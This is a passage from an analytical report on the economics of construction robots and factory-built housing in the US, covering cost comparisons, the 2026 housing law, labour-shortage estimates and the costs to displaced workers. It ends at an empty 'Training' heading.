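D.R. Horton's 2026 agreement with Promise Robotics avoids some of these mistakes. Promise, a Toronto company with about 80 employees, will supply the parts for more than 1,250 mostly single-storey homes around Phoenix over several years. Scott (2026) reports in *Promise Robotics strikes deal to supply largest US homebuilder DR Horton* that the Phoenix factory will cover just 16,000 square feet, roughly the floor area of seven new American houses. Production should begin in early 2027.

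The company fits standard industrial robots with its own tools and software. The software turns an existing house design into instructions for the robots, which assemble walls, floors, stairs and roofs. If this works well, the factory could switch between designs without long reprogramming, which would weaken Potter's objection that houses vary too much. Flat parts are also cheaper to ship than finished rooms.

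Horton gets the output of a factory without paying to build one. Promise bears much of the risk that housing sales will fall, although a small plant with off-the-shelf robots should be cheaper to keep idle than Legal & General's. The order also gives Promise the kind of steady demand that supporters of factory building ask for, though a single large customer can also withdraw it.

The deal is still a plan. Promise had completed just over 200 homes when it announced the agreement, so Horton's order is for about six times as many homes as it had built. Edelen (2026), in *Canadian robotics firm raises $28M to fuel Arizona expansion*, reports that Promise raised the $28M in November for a wider North American network. Investors' confidence is not evidence about costs, and Katerra raised far more money.

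The possible saving is also modest. Framing, including the timber, makes up about 11% of the price of a typical new house. If the robots cut that by a quarter, the saving would be less than 3% of the house's price. According to Kaufman, Promise has begun to add plumbing, heating and cooling parts, which would raise the possible saving. He suggests watching whether Horton expands the programme beyond its first order. That would be better evidence than the announcement, since Horton will by then know what the parts really cost.

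### What the 2026 housing law changes

The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act became law on July 11, 2026, without the president's signature (Orrick, *21st Century ROAD to Housing bill becomes law without president's signature*, 2026). Its most concrete change for factory-built housing is that a home no longer needs a permanent steel chassis to meet the federal definition of a manufactured home. The definition now covers homes "with or without a permanent chassis" (quoted in North Carolina General Assembly, *Regulatory Reform Act of 2026*, 2026).

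A maker can now take the steel frame back after delivery and reuse it. Axios cites an estimate that this saves $5,000 to $10,000 a home, or about 4 to 7% of the recent average price of $135,000, if manufacturers pass it on. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2025) put the saving at up to 9% for an average single-section home. Owners lose little, because only 5 to 7% of these homes ever move. The saving comes from steel, not from automation or fewer hours of work per home.

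The effect on design could matter more. Without a chassis, makers can more easily build lower homes, homes over basements, duplexes and multi-storey buildings, all under the national code. Some of these would compete directly with modular homes. The law therefore brings more kinds of homes under the national code but does not create a national code for modular building. Separately, HUD's *Revising the Definition of “Manufactured Home” to Lower Housing Costs* proposes dropping the chassis requirement for upper-floor sections.

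HUD must still write construction standards for homes without a chassis, and each state must certify that it treats them the same as homes with one. Many states define a manufactured home by its permanent chassis and will have to amend their own laws, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026).

For modular housing, the law mostly requires studies. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages and construction loans, must examine what keeps its lending from working for modular projects. HUD must then consider changing the schedule on which lenders pay out money, according to the *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026) from Senator Van Hollen's office. A new schedule could fix the mismatch over deposits, but the law doesn't require one. Engineering News-Record's *Builders Await Implementation Plans as Landmark Housing Bill Becomes Law* reports that modular builders welcomed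 the law and hope to influence the rules that follow.

The law also raises federal loan limits for manufactured homes and authorises grants for pre-approved building plans, which could give factories more repeat work. Congress has yet to fund many of the law's programmes. The law leaves zoning to local governments, so a town that bans manufactured homes from its residential streets can generally keep doing so unless its state intervenes.

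## What robots have done on building sites

Contractors have been trying to use robots profitably on building sites since the early 1980s. Unlike factory machines, which have the work brought to them, these robots have to go to the work. They have made some tasks much cheaper and others more expensive. Whether a robot saves money often depends on how many hours a week there is work for it.

### Japan's first construction robots

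In 1983 the Japanese contractor Shimizu introduced a robot that sprayed fireproofing onto steel beams. Over the next decade or so, Shimizu and its large rivals built well over a hundred kinds of machine, including robots that smoothed concrete floors, painted façades and lifted ceiling panels. Shimizu and Obayashi also built a few high-rises by putting a covered factory on top of the structure, with automated cranes and welding robots inside, and jacking the factory up as each floor was finished.

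Japanese contractors built the robots because they could not find enough workers. When the country's property boom collapsed in the early 1990s, there was less to build and the shortage eased, which removed the main reason to pay for the robots. Most of the machines were also heavy, did only one task and needed specialists to set them up in each new place. Contractors had dropped most of them by the end of the decade.

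### A curved wall in Switzerland

For DFAB HOUSE, an experimental house near Zurich, a mobile robot helped build a double-curved concrete wall about 12 metres long. The robot bent, cut and welded steel wire into a dense mesh, which served as both reinforcement and formwork (the mould that holds wet concrete). Workers then filled the mesh with a special concrete and finished the surface by hand.

*Productivity of Digital Fabrication in Construction* (de Soto, Agustí-Juan and colleagues, 2018) examines whether this saved money by comparing the wall with one built in the usual way. It makes the same comparison for a straight wall. *Sustainability Assessment and Development of Guidelines for Digital Fabrication in Construction* (Agustí Juan, 2018) gives the detailed results.

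| Wall | Usual method | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | $7,211, 24 hours | $22,101, 69 hours |
| Double-curved | $53,955, 66 hours | $23,268, 75 hours |

The robot tripled the cost of the straight wall and more than halved the cost of the curved one, although it was slower on both. Those times are for whole crews, which differed in size. Multiplying each task's hours by the number of people doing it shows that the curved wall took about 260 hours of labour by hand and 190 with the robot, including the technician who looked after it. The straight wall took about 90 hours by hand and 170 with the robot.

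Only the robot-built curved wall existed. The researchers timed its construction, adjusted the figures for a straight wall, and estimated those for the conventional walls from contractors' information and published work rates. They used American wages. They priced the robot at $125,000 because the prototype would have cost far more.

Most of the saving on the curved wall comes from avoiding custom formwork, which accounts for about $40,000 of the conventional cost. But a contractor can use this formwork up to four times if the walls have the same shape. Over four walls, the formwork would cost about $10,000 per wall, which would reduce the conventional cost to roughly $24,600 per wall and the robot's saving from about $31,000 to little more than $1,000. The robot is therefore better suited to building one unusual wall than many identical ones, whereas one would expect a factory robot to be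 better suited to identical products.

DFAB HOUSE's *MESH MOULD* advertises complex shapes "at no extra cost". This is nearly right for walls built by the same robot, since a curved one costs only 5% more than a straight one. But the curved wall costs more than three times as much as an ordinary straight wall.

The robot itself adds only $59 to the cost of the curved wall, while the people who supervise it and feed it wire cost $7,654. The $59 depends on an assumed working life of 90,000 hours, or 45 years at 2,000 hours a year. A life of 10,000 hours would still add only about $500 a wall. The amount of work available for the robot matters more. If its owner could sell only ten such walls before the robot became obsolete, the robot would add $12,500 to the cost of each.

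Agustí Juan also estimates that a faster welder, a faster arm and automatic wire feeding would together halve the time needed for the curved wall, to 36.5 hours. They would cut its cost by only 19%, because the concrete, the steel base and the hand finishing would cost the same. With these improvements, the robot would pay for itself after about 25 walls, compared with conventional construction that reuses formwork.

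### Ten machines compared with the usual method

In a broader comparison published in 2022, graduate students at Stanford University and the University of Lima paired ten machines with 12 projects and estimated what each machine would change. The projects were run by 11 contractors in countries including the United States, Peru, Japan and Denmark. In the table, "rebar" means the steel bars that reinforce concrete.

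| Task | Usual method | With the machine | Change in cost | Share of work redone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking out a site | Two workers, 57 hours | 5.5 hours | −84% | 5% → 3% |
| Inspecting a warehouse roof | 8 hours | Drone, 20 minutes | −51% | 10% → 2% |
| Moving materials in an office block | Five workers, day shift | Two robots and an operator on two shifts, two workers by day | −41% | 3% → 1% |
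| Lifting scaffold parts | Ten workers | Four workers | −33% | 32% → 26% |
| Tying rebar on a bridge | Six workers | Two workers | −29% | 5% → 2.5–3% |
| Finishing drywall | Five workers | Five to seven workers with one or two robots, half the time | −8% | No figure |
| Drilling ceilings | Three crews, 300 holes a day | One operator, 500 holes a day | +6% | No figure |
| Hauling earth | Driver in the cab | Remote operator, slightly slower | +13% | No figure |
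| Scanning two occupied floors | Two workers, five days | Four-legged robot, no faster | Higher | 20% → 15% |
| Drilling overhead | Unaided worker | Worker in an exoskeleton, same speed | +73% | No figure |

Six machines lowered costs and four raised them, with an average saving of 13%. That average gives a small surveying job the same weight as a bridge, so it is weak evidence of the savings across construction as a whole. The machines did more to reduce physical strain than costs, removing an average of 72% of the repetitive or physically awkward work.

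The table is closer to a set of feasibility studies than to trials, because many of the robot figures are estimates for a chosen project, not measurements of the robot working there. The robot makers and contractors supplied the data. The students had nine weeks, and for some tasks nobody had recorded how often workers had to redo the work.

Several of the savings came from something other than faster robots. Obayashi's material carriers took 50% longer than people to move the same load, mostly because of time spent finding the materials. They still saved money because they also worked at night, which raised the daily total by 68%. The 41% saving excludes the $12,000 per project for a special lift, which would take about two weeks to recover. The drywall robot, made by the Californian company Canvas, halved the time partly by using a technique that shortened drying, but it wasted 50% more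 material. The drone, which cost $50,000, saved money mainly by finding damage early. It cut the annual cost of inspection and repair from $136,000 to $17,000.

The 84% saving on marking out a site is hard to reproduce. Hiring the robot for a month, including maintenance and training, cost $6,800. That would be 16% of the manual cost only if the two surveyors each cost more than $370 an hour. The calculation presumably included only part of the month's cost, which is misleading unless the robot has other work for the rest of the month.

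The drilling comparison also depends on its baseline, which assumed that workers would otherwise drill all 10,000 holes by hand. But the contractor often set metal inserts into the slab before the concrete hardened, which left only about 5% of the holes for a robot or a worker to drill.

All ten machines needed a person nearby, usually one for each robot. The hauling machine moved the driver out of the cab, which is safer, but the contractor in Lima still paid an operator and now paid for the software too. The machine's maker expected one person to supervise several machines later.

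### What an hour of robot work costs

A contractor can compare a robot with a crew by working out the cost of each unit of output, such as a hole or a square metre of finished wall:

cost per unit = (R/h + n × w + c) / q

R is the robot's weekly cost. For a rented robot, this is the rent plus the cost of moving and setting it up. For one the contractor owns, it is the purchase price spread over the robot's working life, plus interest, maintenance, moving and set-up. The robot does useful work for h hours a week, with n people who each cost w an hour. Supplies such as wire or paint cost c an hour, and q is the number of units produced per hour.

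TyBot, the rebar-tying robot in the table, travels along a gantry above a bridge deck and ties about 1,000 bar crossings an hour. Its American maker rented it out for $3,600 a week, and labour on the bridge cost $100 an hour per worker. Two people with the robot did the daily work of six without it. Six workers cost $600 an hour, or 60 cents a tie at 1,000 ties an hour. The wire costs about the same either way, so c can be left out.

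| Hours of tying per week | Rent per hour of tying | Rent plus two workers | Cost per tie | Compared with six workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $450 | $650 | 65 cents | 8% more |
| 16 | $225 | $425 | 42.5 cents | 29% less |
| 24 | $150 | $350 | 35 cents | 42% less |
| 40 | $90 | $290 | 29 cents | 52% less |

The students' published saving was also 29%, which matches the robot working two eight-hour shifts a week. It breaks even at nine hours a week. Its hours could easily fall below that, because other workers must lay the bars before it can tie them, and the students expected it to be active only one or two days a week on this bridge. A faster robot would not help much, because it would spend more of the week waiting for bars to be laid.

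The table assumes that the two workers have other work when the robot is idle. It also leaves out set-up, which takes between half an hour and four hours, and the six days of training that the maker gives a supervisor. On a six-week job with 16 hours of tying a week, four hours of set-up by two people and six days of the supervisor's wages would add about $58 an hour and reduce the saving from 29% to 19%. The next job would not need the training.

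Wages matter just as much. If labour cost $50 an hour instead of $100, the robot would lose money on the same bridge, because six workers would cost $300 an hour and the robot with two workers would cost $325 at 16 hours a week.

Idle time may also explain why the drilling robot raised costs despite its speed. The manual crews needed 1,840 hours of labour at $30 an hour, while the robot needed 437 hours plus rent of $15,000 a month. Both also needed 72 hours of coordination. With one month's rent, the robot would have been 47% cheaper. With three months' rent, it would have been 5% more expensive, close to the published 6%. At 500 holes a day, drilling 10,000 holes takes 20 working days, so the contractor was probably paying for a robot that was often idle.

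The scaffolding robot also left little room for delay. It cost $10,000 a month to rent and saved 360 hours of labour at $55 an hour, or $19,800. A second month's rent for the same scaffold would have wiped out the net saving of $9,800.

### From one task to a whole building

A robot lowers the price of a building by the percentage it saves on a task multiplied by that task's share of the price. Drywall makes up about 2% of the price of a typical new American house, or $14,000. If the Canvas robot's 8% saving applied to all of that, the house would be $1,100 cheaper, or less than 0.2%. The actual saving would be smaller, because the robot only finishes the walls. Marking out a house takes a small part of the total labour, so an 84% saving there would barely change the price.

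Large savings on a building would therefore require robots in most trades. Construction is 64% of the price of a new house, so if every part of it became 13% cheaper, the average in the students' comparison, the price would fall by about 8%. This is about the same as in the earlier example, where robots halve site labour and cost half of what they save. But nobody has shown savings like that in plumbing, wiring, roofing or carpentry. The ten machines did work that was easy to automate, and four of them still cost more than the usual method.

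A robot can be worth more than its direct saving if it lets other trades start sooner or prevents mistakes. A misplaced line on the floor can lead to a wall in the wrong place. In the students' comparison, the share of work that had to be redone fell from about 10% to 5% on average. Redoing work can cost much more than marking the line, but that cost is hard to measure, and the comparison did not trace it through a whole project.

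### Printed walls

Companies that print houses have made the boldest claims about cost. In 2021 SQ4D, a New York company, put a printed house of about 1,400 square feet on sale for $299,999 and said this was half the price of comparable new homes nearby.

Printing can't explain a discount that large. Framing and exterior wall finish make up about 14% of the price of a typical new house, so a printer that did all of this work for free, materials included, would cut the price by only that much. If comparable homes cost $600,000, that would be $84,000, and the other $216,000 would have to come from elsewhere, such as cheaper land, plainer finishes or a company's willingness to give up profit on a showpiece.

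A realistic saving is much smaller, because framing includes floors and the roof, which carpenters usually still build. If walls account for half of the framing, the printed part makes up about 9% of the price. Making that part 30% cheaper would reduce the price by less than 3%, or about $17,000 on the NAHB's average house. The 30% is only an illustration, and printed walls could just as well cost more than timber ones.

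The Swiss wall gives some reason to expect that. A machine that builds without formwork saves most where formwork is expensive. By one estimate, formwork accounts for more than half the cost of even a plain concrete structure and up to three-quarters for a double-curved one. Most American houses have straight timber-framed walls, which need no formwork. A printer has a better chance of competing with concrete or masonry walls, or where the design has curves.

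The largest American test so far is a development of 100 houses at Wolf Ranch, near Austin, Texas. ICON, a 3D-printing company, printed the walls, and Lennar, one of the country's largest housebuilders, built the rest. In 2024 the houses were on sale for about $450,000 to nearly $600,000, a range that included the average price of a new American house that year. Printing clearly works at this scale, but buyers got no obvious discount. The builder's costs might have been lower than these prices suggest, or higher if it accepted a loss to prove the new method.

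### Earthmoving, solar farms and humanoids

Robots have the best prospects where there are weeks of repetitive work and few people in the way, as in earthmoving on large sites. At the Naruse Dam in northern Japan, the contractor Kajima has used automated dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers for regular production, with three or four people supervising up to 14 machines. That ratio matters more for labour costs than the speed of any one machine. But a dam is unusually well suited to automation, because the machines repeat the same routes for months and Kajima can keep people out of the area. Such automated projects are still rare even in Japan, despite the government's 2040 target for saving site labour.

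Two younger companies want to automate ordinary excavators. Bedrock Robotics, an American company founded by former engineers from the self-driving car company Waymo, fits sensors and a computer to existing machines. Gravis Robotics, which grew out of research at ETH Zurich, sells a similar kit. *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reports that the investor SoftBank backed Gravis in a $200 million funding round in August 2026. SoftBank also backed Katerra, so its support indicates how much money is available for the idea but not whether it cuts costs. Neither company has published figures to compare with the crew sizes, hours and costs that the Swiss researchers reported for a single wall.

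Digging is harder to automate than hauling because an excavator has to respond to soil that changes with every scoop and avoid any buried pipes, while a truck follows a route. In Bedrock's early work on large sites, people supervised the machines. As with the hauling machine in Lima, the labour saving depends on whether one person can eventually supervise several excavators.

Self-driving excavators could lower the price of a house only slightly. All site work, including permits and fees, makes up only about 5% of the price, and even free excavation would save only part of that. Roads, dams and large industrial sites require moving far more earth, so self-driving excavators could affect civil engineering well before they affect home prices.

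Solar farms are another promising place for robots. A 100-megawatt farm built with 500-watt panels needs 200,000 of them, nearly identical and set in rows on open ground. AES, an American power company, has used a robot called Maximo to lift panels into place on its own projects. When AES announced the robot in 2024, it claimed that Maximo could cut installation time and cost by as much as half. That saving applies only to installation. If installing panels were 5% of the cost of a farm, for example, halving it would save 2.5% of the total.

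Humanoid robots are much further from regular work. In 2018 AIST, a Japanese research institute, showed a humanoid picking up a sheet of plasterboard and screwing it to a wall. It worked slowly in a mock-up, and measured trials on working sites are still hard to find. A humanoid that could hang boards in the morning and carry tiles in the afternoon would have less idle time than a machine that only ties rebar, so it might lower the cost per building even at a higher price per hour. That is the best economic argument for humanoids on building sites, but it depends on their doing each job reasonably fast, which nobody has yet shown.

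### What contractors say they use

BuiltWorlds (2026), a research and membership network for construction technology, reported that 79% of the general and specialty (single-trade) contractors in its latest survey used robots on site to some degree, up from 29% in 2025. Trade magazines repeated the claim in August 2026 in articles such as BD+C's *Adoption of jobsite robotics doubles in 2026* (2026), which BuiltWorlds wrote itself.

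BuiltWorlds' other publications contradict this increase. A year earlier, BuiltWorlds put the 2025 figure at 46%, down from 65% in 2024, according to Construction Briefing's *Construction robotics sentiment improves as usage dips* (2025). The summary of BuiltWorlds' *2026 Annual Equipment & Robotics Benchmarking Report* (2026) describes a rise of nearly 45%, far less than the reported rise from 29% to 79%.

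The breakdown suggests a more believable number, 67%. BuiltWorlds' *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026) reports that 32% of respondents had only piloted or tried a robot in 2026, 19% used robots selectively and 16% used them regularly across projects. The total is about 45% more than 46%. On this reading, adoption fell in 2025 and then returned to roughly its 2024 level. Only 35% of respondents had gone beyond pilots, and none said that robots were a standard part of their operations.

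The sample also seems to be tiny. Most of the published percentages match a sample of 31, in which five respondents would be 16%, six 19%, ten 32% and fourteen 45%. Even with a random sample of that size, the 67% could be off by about 17 points in either direction. The sample almost certainly wasn't random, because contractors who answer a technology network's questions about robots are likely to be more interested in robots than most. The industry's many firms with ten or fewer employees probably use robots far less.

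The survey is a better guide to what early users do with robots. Marking out floors and sites was the most common use, at 45%, followed by scanning and documenting finished work, at 35%. No other task exceeded 6%. Respondents had most often adopted robots from Boston Dynamics, maker of the four-legged Spot, and most often piloted those from Dusty Robotics, which print floor plans onto concrete. These robots help carpenters and electricians put things in the right place but don't do the carpentry or wiring.

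When BuiltWorlds asked companies why they used robots, 39% chose greater accuracy and 32% chose less manual effort, while only 16% chose lower project costs.

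## Worker shortages, wages and the cost of losing a construction job

Contractors often describe robots as a way to do work they can't find people to do. On this view, a drywall robot fills a vacancy without displacing a worker. Whether this is true depends on how many vacancies there are and whether contractors would stop buying robots once they had filled them.

### Vacancies in the official count

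The US government's monthly survey of job openings counts only unfilled positions for which employers are actively recruiting. Construction had 213,000 openings at the end of October 2025, 36,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to EC&M's *Construction Job Openings Remain ‘Extraordinarily Low’ in October* (2025). A month later the count was 292,000, so single months are not very reliable. Openings made up 3.4% of all construction jobs, filled and unfilled, in November and 2.4% in February 2026 (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings* (2026)).

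Construction job openings were well below their level of two years earlier because there was less to build, especially housing, according to NAHB's *Construction Job Openings Increased in November* (2026). Construction Owners reports that contractors hired fewer people in 2024 and 2025 than in any two years since 2015 and 2016. February's hiring rate was the lowest on record, according to Construction Superintendent's *Slowest Rate of Construction Hiring on Record in February*.

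The labour market seems to have tightened later in 2026. Layoffs were very low in August, and nearly 200,000 construction workers quit in September, the most in over three years (Phillips, 2026, *Nearly 200K construction workers quit in September*). People tend to quit when they expect to find something better, though some of these workers will have left the industry.

If machines did half of the work of eight million construction employees, they would do the equivalent of four million jobs. Even 292,000 vacancies would account for less than 10% of that. The claim that robots only fill vacancies is therefore plausible for the few robots on sites today, but not for an industry that automates half of its work.

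Supporters of the claim have a better argument based on retirement. One-fifth of construction workers are over 55, according to Construction in Focus' *U.S. demand for construction talent continues to grow*. That is about 1.6 million people, and if they all left over ten years, contractors could shrink the workforce by 160,000 a year without laying anyone off. But young people would lose the chance to take those jobs.

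### How a trade association reaches 456,000

Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a trade association of mostly non-union contractors, estimates that the industry must attract 349,000 workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027 (Construction Executive's *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (2026)). News reports, including Ma (2026) in *Fortune*, have repeated the larger number.

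ABC starts with a forecast of how much construction spending will grow after inflation, then converts that growth into jobs at a fixed rate. In the 2025 version, the rate was about 3,550 jobs for each extra $1 billion, according to Contractor Supply's *ABC* (2025). An extra $20 billion would require about 71,000 workers. The model also includes current job openings and people expected to retire or leave. Construction in Focus attributes most of the need for workers to these departures.

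Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC) estimates that the industry needs to recruit 349,000 people over the whole of 2026, whereas the official survey counts the jobs that are empty on one day. A contractor that loses a carpenter every month and takes two weeks to replace each one recruits 12 carpenters a year but has an average of half a vacancy at any time. Government forecasters expect the industry to add only about 36,000 jobs a year between 2024 and 2034. ABC calls the 349,000 "net new workers", which is confusing if most of them would replace people who leave.

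The estimates also change a great deal. Construction Dive reports that ABC put the industry's need at more than half a million workers in both 2023 and 2024, and at 439,000 in 2025. In January 2025 ABC expected the industry to need 499,000 workers in 2026, according to Construction Superintendent, but a year later it had cut that estimate by 30%, to 349,000. Contractors' unusually low hiring in 2024 and 2025 suggests that the need was less pressing than those numbers imply.

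ABC's model can't show how many robots the industry needs, because it assumes a fixed amount of labour per dollar of building. If machines cut that labour by 10%, an extra $1 billion of building would require about 3,200 workers instead of 3,550.

ABC's chief economist, Anirban Basu, warns that failing to attract enough workers would put "further upward pressure on labor costs". Higher labor costs mean higher pay for bricklayers and other building workers, so a robot that relieves a shortage can leave them worse off even if it replaces none of them.

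Around 1970, nonsupervisory construction workers in the United States earned roughly 50% more per hour than nonsupervisory workers across the private sector. They now earn only about 20% more. Weaker unions explain part of the change, but a severe shortage of workers lasting decades should have pushed relative pay up.

### What contractors reported in 2026

The Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), whose members include union and non-union firms, surveyed contractors in July and August 2026 with NCCER, a training organisation. AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis*, based on 1,830 responses, reports that 87% of the firms surveyed had openings for craft workers (people in the manual trades) and a quarter had at least 11 such openings. Half of the firms with craft openings found them harder to fill than a year earlier.

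These are percentages of firms, so they are compatible with the low official rate. Suppose 100 firms have 40 workers each, and 87 of the firms have one opening. Then 87% of firms are looking for someone, but only about 2% of jobs are vacant. The sample leans towards large contractors, with 10% taking in more than $500 million a year. AGC uses the results to argue for training money and work visas.

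The industry was also cutting jobs. Over the year, 37% of firms had reduced their headcount by at least 5%, while 34% had increased it by at least 5%. Pay is better evidence that good workers were scarce, because raises cost contractors money, and 55% had raised craft workers' base pay by more than they had the year before.

Robots do little to relieve the worst shortages. Electricians, mechanics and heating and cooling technicians were the hardest craft workers to find, with 77 to 81% of firms that had such openings reporting difficulty filling them. On-site robots mostly mark floors and scan finished work. A robot that drills ceilings could help a little. If drilling takes up 5% of an electrician's week, 20 electricians with the robot could do the work of 21. Robots are better suited to concrete work, because concrete crews are also hard to find and machines can take over more of what they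 do.

Just over half of contractors (51%) expect robots and AI to have a positive effect on the industry over the next five years, while 8% expect a negative one. AGC concludes that "technology is unlikely to eliminate the industry's need for people." That is surely right, but it is also consistent with the 2018 projection, which left only about half of the jobs in place.

### Data centres and immigration enforcement

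Much of the current competition for workers comes from data centres, the large computing sites that AI companies need. In AGC's survey, 28% of firms had worked on one in the past year. Among firms reporting on the effects of these projects, 58% said the projects increased competition for skilled workers and 49% said they pushed up wages. Of all respondents, 55% had seen at least one other project cancelled, postponed or scaled back.

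The staffing company Kelly Services suggests recruiting data-centre workers from the telecommunications and electricity-grid industries (Kalser, 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*). This might only move the shortage to those industries. Ed Brady, who runs the training organisation Home Builders Institute, thinks the data-centre boom is making it harder for housebuilders to find workers (Binsacca, 2026, *The Impact of Data Center Construction on Housing's Labor Pool*).

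An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so this boom could end before new apprentices qualify. Contractors who buy robots because of the boom could end up like Japan's in the 1990s, when a property slump ended the worker shortage that had justified the machines. Robots are also more likely to displace workers through layoffs if they arrive just before a slump.

The supply of workers from abroad may be shrinking too. Immigrants accounted for all of the net growth in the building trades between 2013 and 2024, according to research from Harvard's Joint Center for Housing Studies cited in *Amid immigration crackdown, US craft workers increasingly older, foreign-born* (Loria, 2026). In AGC's survey, 16% of firms said subcontractors had lost workers because of immigration enforcement in the previous six months, and 12% said workers had left or failed to appear. But 71%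 reported no effect, and effects varied widely by region.

Removing immigrants does not necessarily open jobs for other workers. When the United States ended a programme for Mexican farm workers in 1964, farms switched to machines or to crops that needed less labour. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found no measurable rise in American farm workers' wages. Troup Howard, Mengqi Wang and Dayin Zhang found that an immigration enforcement programme begun in 2008 reduced both housebuilding and work for American-born builders, whose jobs depended on immigrants doing other tasks. Contractors who used robots to keep those projects going could protect some of the American-born workers' jobs.

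### AI and headcount so far

In October 2026, Berkeley Research Group (BRG) published *Construction Firms Are Investing Millions in AI*, a survey of builders and developers. Among North American respondents, 18% had added staff in certain areas because of AI and 11% had cut staff, Loria reports. More firms had changed how teams were organised (46%) or retrained employees (38%).

The survey does not show that AI created more jobs than it eliminated. If 18 firms each hired two data specialists and 11 firms each cut ten office workers, the net loss would be 74 jobs. The respondents are also not typical, since more than two-thirds had invested at least $250,000 in AI over two years, which a ten-person roofing firm is very unlikely to do. Only 15% had fully integrated the technology, so larger effects on staffing may not have had time to appear.

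Double-digit cost savings were common, but few companies accurately assessed the value of their AI, according to Building Design + Construction's *Construction firms have substantial AI investments, but few grasp payback*. The reported savings are therefore hard to trust, and even harder to link to changes in jobs.

Kenny Ingram, an executive at the software company IFS, gives a similar account in Global Construction Review's *‘Not being used to reduce labour’* (2026). He says he has seen no real evidence of companies using AI to cut labour, and describes a very large contractor that tried to automate purchasing with AI agents but had to recruit purchasing staff for its sites instead. Ingram sells software to contractors, so he has some reason to be reassuring about jobs. The survey and the interview are mainly about office software, so they provide little evidence of what a cheap and capable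 building robot would do.

### Who would lose work

If robots spread first in drywall and painting, immigrants would bear much of the loss. They hold roughly half or more of the jobs in those trades, which usually pay less than electrical work or plumbing. Unauthorised immigrants would get the least help, because they can't claim unemployment insurance or enrol in most federally funded retraining.

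Operating engineers, who run heavy machines, are often well paid, which gives employers more reason to automate their work. Many belong to unions, and a member who leaves the industry may give up seniority and the chance to build a larger union pension. Union hiring halls, which send members to contractors that need them, can help displaced members find work as long as their skill is still in demand somewhere.

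Older workers would be less likely to lose their jobs if contractors relied on retirement to shrink their crews, but any who were laid off would have fewer years to learn another trade. Beginners would have more time to learn, but robots could take over the work they learn on.

First-year apprentices carry boards, mark out walls, sand and drill, and this work helps pay for their training. Suppose an apprentice costs a contractor $55,000 a year, including a supervisor's time, and does $45,000 worth of work. The contractor loses $10,000 in the first year and hopes to recover it once the apprentice is more skilled. If a robot takes over a third of the apprentice's work, the first-year loss rises to $25,000. Many contractors would not risk that much on someone who might leave for a rival.

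Some evidence from surgery suggests that robots can make it harder for trainees to learn on the job. Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn to work with robots, observed surgical training in American hospitals. Surgeons needed less help when they used a robot than in conventional operations, so trainees spent much less time operating, and few became competent through the official training. Building apprentices might adapt better, since someone has to learn to run the robots. Robots could also keep some beginners from leaving by making their first months easier. In AGC's survey, 83% of firms lost at least some new field workers within 90 days, and the second most common explanation was the physical demands of the job.

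### What a lost job costs

The 2018 study applied a 32% pay cut to displaced building workers, a figure based on people who had moved to other industries. Research that follows workers for many years gives a wide range of losses. The last column below converts each loss into years of previous pay, assuming an annual loss lasts 20 years and discounting future earnings by 5% a year.

| Workers | Loss of earnings | Rough total, in years of pay |
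|---|---|---|
| Building workers in the 2018 study | 32% a year | 4.0 |
| Long-serving Pennsylvania workers displaced in the early 1980s | About 25% a year, five or six years later | 3.1 |
| American men in mass layoffs, 1980–2005 | Depends on unemployment at the time | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| Swedish workers in declining occupations, 1986–2013 | 2 to 5% in total | 0.2 to 0.6 |

The Pennsylvania estimate comes from Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, who compared displaced workers with similar people who kept their jobs. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated that mass layoffs cost the men who lost their jobs 1.4 years of earnings if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and twice as much, 2.8 years, if it was above 8%.

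Both American studies cover people with several years at one employer. Construction workers change employers more often, so losing one job probably costs them less. But when a whole trade shrinks, they can't simply join another crew. After the housing crash, about 60% of displaced construction workers had moved to other industries or left the labour market by 2013, according to the Census Bureau researchers Hubert Janicki and Erika McEntarfer.

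The Swedish study, by Per-Anders Edin and colleagues, examines the situation closest to gradual automation. It compares everyone who worked in an occupation that later declined, including those who retired or moved on early, with similar workers in other occupations. The average loss of earnings was small, though the lowest-paid workers in each occupation lost up to 8 to 11%. American workers would probably lose more, because Sweden offers more retraining and stronger protection against layoffs.

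A 32% pay cut is therefore plausible for some people who lose a job in a slump, but much too high as an average for a trade that shrinks over forty years. If the average cut were 5%, displaced building workers would lose about $6 billion of the $127.5 billion a year they would have earned, instead of the 2018 study's $41 billion. Beyond lost pay, Daniel Sullivan and von Wachter found that death rates among long-serving men rose sharply in the year after a mass layoff and were still 10 to 15% higher two decades later.

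### Fewer injuries and longer careers

In 2023, 1,075 American construction workers died on the job, a rate of about 9.6 per 100,000 full-time workers, compared with 3.5 across all industries. Geetha Waehrer and colleagues put the total cost of the industry's deaths and injuries in 2002, including lost quality of life, at $11.5 billion, or about $16 billion in 2018 dollars. If automating half of the work removed half of this cost, the gain would be $8 billion a year. That is a fifth of the 2018 study's estimate of lost pay, but slightly more than the loss at the Swedish rate.

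This comparison is very rough, and robots may not reduce danger in proportion to the work they do. Falls, slips and trips cause almost two-fifths of construction deaths. A robot that drills ceilings takes a worker off a ladder, but one that finishes drywall on the ground floor doesn't make a roofer's job safer. Machines that move by themselves also create new risks for anyone nearby.

Factory robots have made work safer, according to research by Rania Gihleb, Osea Giuntella and colleagues. The safety gains go mainly to people who keep their jobs. American areas where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher had about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers a year. They also had more deaths linked to drugs and alcohol, and more mental health problems. In Germany, where factories tended to keep their workers, physical strain and disability fell with no clear harm to mental health.

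Less heavy lifting could let people stay in the trades longer. A 57-year-old plasterer with a bad shoulder might supervise a robot for another eight years instead of claiming disability benefits. That would help the worker and ease the shortage, but leave fewer openings for beginners.

### Training

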